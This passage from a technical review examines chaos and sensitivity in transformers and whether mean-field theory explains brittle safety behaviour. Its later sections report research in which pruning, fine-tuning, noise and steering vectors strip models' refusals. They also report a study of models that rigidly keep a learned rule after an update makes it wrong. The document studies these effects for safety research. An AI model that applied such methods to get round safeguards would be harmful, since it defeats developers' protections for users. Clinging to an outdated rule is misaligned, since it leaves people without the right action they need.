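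With small random weights, most untrained networks drifted towards collapse, where the tokens of a document differ little and in few directions. With large weights, most drifted towards noise, where documents are hard to tell apart. All eight trained models entered the same central region, typically within the first 11% of their depth, and stayed there. Farid found a similar contrast in GPT-2, a 12-layer model. With random weights, the alignment between tokens rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, where 1 means parallel vectors. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

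The drift that theory predicts for random transformers does occur, but training largely removes it. These quantities describe the arrangement of tokens within a text and do not measure how much a small perturbation of that text would grow.

### Growth across layers

Farid measured this growth on eight texts of 16 tokens each, using two models from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The exponent for a single layer is the logarithm of the greatest stretching, minus the growth of the signal. The exponent for the whole network is the same finite-time Lyapunov exponent as for image classifiers, with no correction for signal growth.

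| Exponent per layer | 6-layer model, untrained | 6-layer model, trained | 12-layer model, untrained | 12-layer model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers (average) | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole network | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

After training, a typical layer stretched its most sensitive direction almost five times as far as before. The sensitivity of the whole network changed much less, because successive layers usually stretch different directions most. Lipschitz bounds that multiply together each layer's maximum stretch are pessimistic for the same reason.

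An exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers means that the most stretched perturbation grows about 1,000-fold. Most of this growth reflects growth in the signal itself, since each layer adds to the signal. The published averages imply that the perturbation grew at most about tenfold relative to the signal in both models, before and after training. As in ReLU networks, the absolute exponent can be large even when relative growth is modest.

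Jaca and colleagues found that perturbations also grow unevenly across layers. They perturbed the embedding of a single token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The perturbation grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers, so a constant growth rate per layer describes it poorly.

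They also tested a mean-field formula on the trained model, computing the stretch factor χ1 of each feed-forward step on its own. The formula treats the rows of the weight matrices as uncorrelated and needs only the overall size of the weights and the measured activity of the neurons. It closely matched the exact values in almost every layer, with the main discrepancy in the second and third.

This is good evidence that mean-field averaging can still work after training, provided one measures the neurons' activity instead of deriving it from the initial weights. The stretch factor was above 1 in all but the first few layers. But it leaves out normalisation and the residual connection, and like any stretch factor, it describes random perturbations rather than adversarial ones.

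### Rounding error and near-ties

The final layer gives each possible next token a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, but the same prompt can still produce different text. This is because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects how it rounds them, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together.

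Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In one example, two runs produced the same text up to a point where the leading candidates were "know" and "have". Their probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% in the first run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the second, so the second run chose "have". The gap between the two logits had changed by 0.125. This is the spacing between neighbouring numbers from 16 to 32 in BF16, the 16-bit format the model used, so a single rounding step could have changed the word.

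Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, and answer length typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both variations disappeared. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose answers are much shorter, accuracy varied by 1.7 percentage points and answer length by about 210 tokens in BF16.

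Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, perturbed embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to find the smallest changes that affect the final hidden vector, from which the model computes its logits. They mostly used 32-bit numbers. The smallest perturbations were lost to rounding and left this vector unchanged. Slightly larger ones made it jump irregularly. Perturbations had to be much larger, such as 0.1, before the response depended on their direction in the way the Jacobian predicts.

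For the prompt "The capital of France is", Llama's final vector first changed at a distance of around 10^(−10) along every one of the 4,096 singular directions of the model's Jacobian, even though the Jacobian stretches one direction 615-fold and another hardly at all. This first change is in the last digits of the vector and usually leaves the next token the same.

To study changes in the predicted token, Islam and colleagues moved the embedding to a point where the two leading logits were almost equal, then mapped the leading token in three planes around it, with steps of 10^(−10). About 16% of neighbouring grid points gave different tokens, and each plane broke up into roughly 800 separate regions. A smooth function would have a nearly straight boundary at this scale, so the fragmentation comes from rounding. For ordinary prompts, the leading token was ahead by an average of 0.5 to 1.0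 logits, and tiny perturbations hardly changed this margin.

Islam and colleagues call the irregular behaviour chaotic and report growth factors above a million. Such factors arise when a single rounding jump is divided by an extremely small step. Their own remedy, averaging over 100 slightly different inputs, supports this reading. It lowered one estimate of the growth in the most stretched direction from more than 900, which exceeds the true maximum of 615, to about 600. Over Llama's 32 layers, a factor of 615 corresponds to an exponent of only 0.2 per layer, and part of that may again be growth of the signal.

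### Growth across generated tokens

Jaca and colleagues also measured how perturbations grow as a model generates text. They changed the embeddings of a prompt by a total length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 and compared the resulting texts under greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical tokens, and the difference between their hidden vectors sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs diverged within a few steps.

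Chaos usually means smooth exponential growth, but an exponential curve fitted these jumps poorly. Jaca and colleagues concluded that the discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of an overall exponent, so they measured sensitivity by the number of tokens before the first difference. The model used 16-bit numbers, so rounding may have affected when that difference appeared.

Attention carries the perturbation forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. They also didn't diverge with a window of moderate length, because the model generated enough tokens that were the same in both texts to push the perturbed prompt out of the window. When the window was long enough to still include the prompt, the texts diverged after a delay.

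Jones removed the jumps by feeding back a continuous quantity. Instead of choosing one token, the model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the previous one, so the same smooth map F applies at every step and its exponent is well defined. If the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative of this map is

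DF = (1/T) Σ_p J

where J is the Jacobian of the transformer from the input embedding to the final hidden vector, and Σ_p is the covariance of the embeddings under the next-token probabilities. The temperature T divides the logits before softmax, so a low temperature favours the leading token more strongly.

Suppose only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The factor Σ_p/T is proportional to p(1 − p)/T. At T = 0.1, it is about 5,500 times larger for an exact tie than when one token's logit is higher by 1. Near-ties therefore amplify differences strongly even without rounding error.

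The formula also gives a region in which chaos is impossible. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so Σ_p can stretch a vector by at most a quarter of the squared distance between the two furthest embeddings. If S is the greatest stretching by J at any possible input and R is that largest distance, every step brings all states closer together whenever

T > R²S/4

The loop then settles at a single point from any start. This is a theorem about a trained transformer, but it assumes the worst case at every step. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold is at least 2,700, whereas in four long scans Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. The loop also cannot be chaotic at sufficiently low temperatures if one token always leads by a fixed margin, but this argument fails when the top tokens are nearly tied.

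Chaos was common within the range where it is possible. Jones found positive exponents at some temperatures in 11 of 14 models without further intervention. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden layers, produced chaos in more settings, including 21% of those scanned in a 70-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the extra growth of perturbations came mainly from competition between tokens, while the transformer's own stretching hardly changed.

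The exponent also predicted whether rounding differences would grow. Jones ran each loop twice in 64-bit precision, changing only how the computer grouped the loops. The text differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones. In BF16, the two runs of almost every loop diverged within one or two steps, whether the loop was chaotic or not.

### What the exponents say about attacks

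The sign of the exponent separates order from chaos in a random network. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) confirms this for networks that mix two activation functions. In a wide tanh network with a positive exponent, the decision boundary gets closer to typical inputs as depth increases.

A positive exponent in a language model does not have this meaning, because trained layers differ from one another and the signal grows along with the perturbation. Jones's feedback loops come closest to the original concept because they repeat the same map, but their exponent is a long-run average for a system that differs from ordinary text generation. The growth factors in the rounding experiments do not describe the function the model would compute with exact arithmetic.

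None of these studies tests whether its exponent predicts how easily an attacker can fool the model. Islam and colleagues leave the connection between numerical chaos and adversarial vulnerability to future work, and Farid lists robustness among the open questions about growth across layers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness by the most harmful permitted attack and stability by how little the output probabilities change when the input changes slightly.

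If the two leading logits are nearly equal, a prediction that flips under a small perturbation is weak evidence of vulnerability. Let f be the difference between these logits. The distance to the decision boundary is approximately |f|/‖∇f‖, so it is tiny when f is almost zero, even if the gradient is small. Linear classifiers have such inputs too. Overturning a confident prediction with a small perturbation requires a large gradient, and a test near a tie does not show whether there is one.

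A near-tie flip also gives an attacker little control, because it only swaps two tokens to which the model already gave about equal probability. "I know" and "I have" can begin sentences with the same meaning, and a different chain of reasoning can reach the same answer. When Jones changed how the computer grouped requests, 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's final answers to 256 school mathematics problems changed under greedy decoding. In three reasoning models that sampled their tokens at random, 10% to 22% of answers changed, but none of the 477 answers that finished within the length limit in both runs did.

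Chaos did not predict ordinary mistakes either. Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B 4,000 multiplication problems and also ran the feedback loop on each prompt. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts with chaotic loops, but the difference disappeared after controlling for problem difficulty. Uncertainty about the first token of the answer explained nearly all of the difference.

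## Whether the theory bears on brittle safety behaviour

A language model's safety behaviour consists of refusing harmful requests and following its developers' rules. Developers add most of this behaviour after the main training, using examples of refusals and human preferences between answers. The behaviour can be brittle in three ways. A small change to the text can turn a refusal into an answer, as can a small change to the model's weights or internal activations. The model can also keep following a learned rule when a change of circumstances has made that rule wrong.

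No published work appears to derive any of these failures from mean-field theory, or to test whether a mean-field quantity predicts them. The possible links below are therefore analogies, some closer than others.

### Refusal as a decision with a margin

The theory needs a number whose sign gives the decision. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable one, which compares a refusal with a helpful answer to the same prompt:

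f = log p(refusal) − log p(answer)

If f is positive, the model favours refusing, and the ratio |f|/‖∇f‖ would estimate how far the prompt's embeddings must move before the model prefers to answer. Mean-field theory connects most naturally to safety behaviour through this ratio, because the adversarial distance of a random network is the same ratio.

In the models that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the first few tokens largely determined whether a reply was harmful, so a single number may be an adequate summary even of an answer that runs to hundreds of tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply started with a refusal phrase. The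 paper also found that the probabilities the two versions gave to each token of a harmful answer differed most in the first few tokens, so safety training had done little to discourage the rest of a harmful answer once it had begun.

This fading effect resembles the depth scales of a random network, but Qi and colleagues measured it across positions in the text, not layers. How quickly the effect fades also depends on the training method. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that gradient descent on standard safety objectives mainly changes early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals because every later prediction depends on them.

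Other training methods affect later parts of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before answering, which spread the effect of training across the whole assessment.

Several studies support the idea of a boundary with a measurable margin. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) fitted a linear boundary between safe and unsafe prompts at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two groups separated in early layers and mostly stayed on opposite sides in later ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured how far prompts lay from a classifier's threshold and found that ambiguity near the threshold contributed to both answering harmful requests and refusing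 harmless ones. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that a classification stays correct under random noise, given a large enough margin. The theorem is not specific to safety and does not cover perturbations that an attacker chooses.

These studies measure or use the margin, which corresponds to |f|. Linking them to mean-field theory would also require the gradient and a way to predict it from the network's weights. As with near-tied tokens, a small margin alone does not show that a model is unusually sensitive.

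### Changes to weights and activations

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Removing the weights they found, about 3% of the total (roughly 200 million in a model with 7 billion), raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from 0 to over 90% in some tests, while reducing their general ability only slightly. Keeping these weights fixed protected the model only against minor further training, so more extensive training can apparently undo refusals without changing them.

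Further training can quickly undo a model's refusals. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, six training steps on harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless training data can weaken refusals too, which is harder to explain.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) begin *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* with a theorem on why harmless training might be expected to leave safety intact. Suppose a model has p weights and moves a short distance η in a random direction. The average loss of safety is then approximately

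η² Tr(F) / (2p)

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's answers to safety-related prompts, and Tr(F) is the sum of its eigenvalues. If only m directions matter and all have the same eigenvalue λ, the average loss is η²λm/(2p). A step aimed straight along one of those directions costs η²λ/2, which is p/m times as much. With 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, the ratio is 3 million.

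The geometry is the same as for random perturbations in the linear baseline. If training updates were random, their effects would mostly average out, and training on unrelated tasks would do almost no harm to safety behaviour. Experiments contradict this prediction. Springer and colleagues conclude that training updates are not random and that the sensitive directions change during training.

They also show how a training path that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can bend towards them. The displacement along these directions can grow as the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows as the square of the displacement. In their model, the loss of safety therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

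The experiments computed how much the weight changes from training on seven datasets overlapped with the sensitive directions in two small models. They did not test the fourth-power law directly. When all the weights could change, the overlap separated most of the datasets that badly damaged safety from the milder ones. It did not do so for LoRA, a method that restricts how the weights can change and uses fewer computing resources.

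Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added random noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows some of their results. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a higher value means lower general ability. A separate classifier judged which answers were harmful.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Harmful answers | Answers without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
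| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise at 10% of normal variation | 15.9 | 25.7% | 31.5% |

Random noise weakened refusals, but it also damaged general ability. Rounding the weights had little effect on perplexity, yet it produced more harmful answers than the strongest weight noise, so the size of a change is evidently a poor guide to its effect on safety. The difference may arise because rounding errors, unlike Gaussian noise, depend on the weights.

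Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap as the average increase in the safety-training loss when random noise of scale ρ perturbs the weights. For small ρ, the gap is about ρ²/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. It is close to a mean-field average, since the stretch factor χ1 also averages over random perturbations, but χ1 involves perturbing a layer's input in random networks, while the gap involves perturbing the weights of one trained model. After safety training, Liu and colleagues used a few extra steps to reduce the gap, which lowered the share of harmful answers under the activation noise in the table from 21.1% to 19.9%.

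Studies of activations also show that direction matters. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations in one layer, using 1,000 directions and 100 harmful prompts. In the paper's 2026 version, this raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%. These changes were large, with added vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average activation.

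In a model with 4,096 neurons per layer, adding a random vector twice as long as the activation shifts the activation along any fixed direction by only about 3% of the activation's length. The sum is about 2.2 times as long as the original activation, so normalisation shrinks the original signal to about 45% of its usual size. This may weaken refusals even though the random vector doesn't push specifically against them.

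Vectors with a meaningful direction can have a larger effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), shifting a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations towards a benign concept raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%. The effect depended on how much the shift overlapped with the direction associated with refusal, and removing that overlap reduced the damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes earlier evidence that removing the overlap does not fully restore safety, so the refusal direction does not explain all of the damage. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes the damage as a smaller safety margin, because harmful prompts come to resemble benign ones inside the model.

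### When a learned rule becomes wrong

A model can also fail by being too stable. "Do not interfere with running processes" is usually a safe rule, but it is harmful if a process is encrypting all the files on a server. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice dilemmas of this kind, each in its original form and with an update that made a different action right. Two sets of 100 commonsense questions, altered in the same way, served as controls.

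When models had originally chosen the right action, they wrongly kept it after the update in 32.4% of the safety dilemmas, compared with 15.1% of the commonsense questions. The rate was higher for safety in all 12 models, by 0.8 to 55.8 percentage points. Accuracy on the original dilemmas did not predict this rigidity. In dilemmas about scarce resources, every model scored above 90% before the update, but models wrongly kept between 13.7% and 90.0% of their originally correct choices.

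Choi and Kwon then analysed 121 written explanations of failures from 11 models. Ten of the models acknowledged the update every time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 59% of its failures. In 76% of the explanations, the model wrote that it would reject this kind of action whatever the situation. These models were following a learned policy rather than misreading the question.

Some of this rigidity may be justified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as a possible manipulation in 67% of its 21 failures, and a user could invent an emergency to get a model to break a rule. Choi and Kwon regard this response as excessive suspicion, but they acknowledge that their measure may count reasonable distrust as brittleness. They also warn that making models more likely to accept updates could make them easier to manipulate.

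The adversarial distance cannot detect this failure, because its definition does not include the correct answer. A model that never changed its choice would have an infinite adversarial distance and would fail every altered dilemma. The ordered phase is the closest mean-field counterpart, but an ordered network loses the difference between its inputs, while most of these models described the update correctly and still made the wrong choice. These models also adapted much better to commonsense questions than to safety questions, and a single stretch factor for the whole network would not explain that difference.

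### What an average over random weights leaves out

Random networks contain nothing that corresponds to refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced how refusal arises in OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. For each version, Labunets computed a direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts. Before safety training, the model rarely refused, and interfering with this direction had almost no effect on refusals. After the first stage of safety training, the model refused nearly all harmful prompts tested, and the direction helped control whether it refused.

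The change is also low-dimensional. Labunets found that the differences between harmful prompts and the benign average had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it roughly counts the matrix's dominant directions. A change in so few directions would barely affect an average over all of them. If a layer stretched three of the 2,048 directions twice as much as the others, its mean squared stretch would rise by only 0.4%.

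Refusal also depends on particular layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports weight transplants between models in which refusals depended mainly on feed-forward steps, and layers 8 to 11 were especially important. By contrast, in a wide random network whose signals have settled at a fixed length, all layers have the same stretch factor.

The strongest objection is that the number of directions depends on the wording of the training data. If every refusal in the training set begins with the same token, the matrix of first-token targets has a stable rank of 1. With 16 equally common openings, it is 16. When Labunets trained the model on refusals with more varied openings, the activation changes spread over more directions, and interfering with a single direction had less effect. Two networks with identical initial weights could therefore differ in how brittle their refusals are,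 but a theory based only on the initial weights would predict the same brittleness for both.

Part of the theory of training may still apply. Labunets shows that a small training step on one example changes its activation by approximately

−η J Jᵀ g

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and J is the matrix of the activation's derivatives with respect to the weights. The product J Jᵀ has the same form as the neural tangent kernel, but here it comes from a trained model and depends on everything the model has learned. The mean-field formula that Jaca and colleagues tested likewise needed measurements from the trained model.

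*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) uses a statistical-physics model to describe the success rate of repeated attempts to get past a network's safeguards. Biroli fits the physics model's five parameters to data rather than deriving them from the network's weights.

A direct test of the link would measure f and its gradient on many harmful prompts, in models that differ only in their refusal training. If |f|/‖∇f‖ predicted which refusals survive a given amount of noise, that would support the margin picture. The result would support mean-field theory only if the theory could also predict the size of the gradient.
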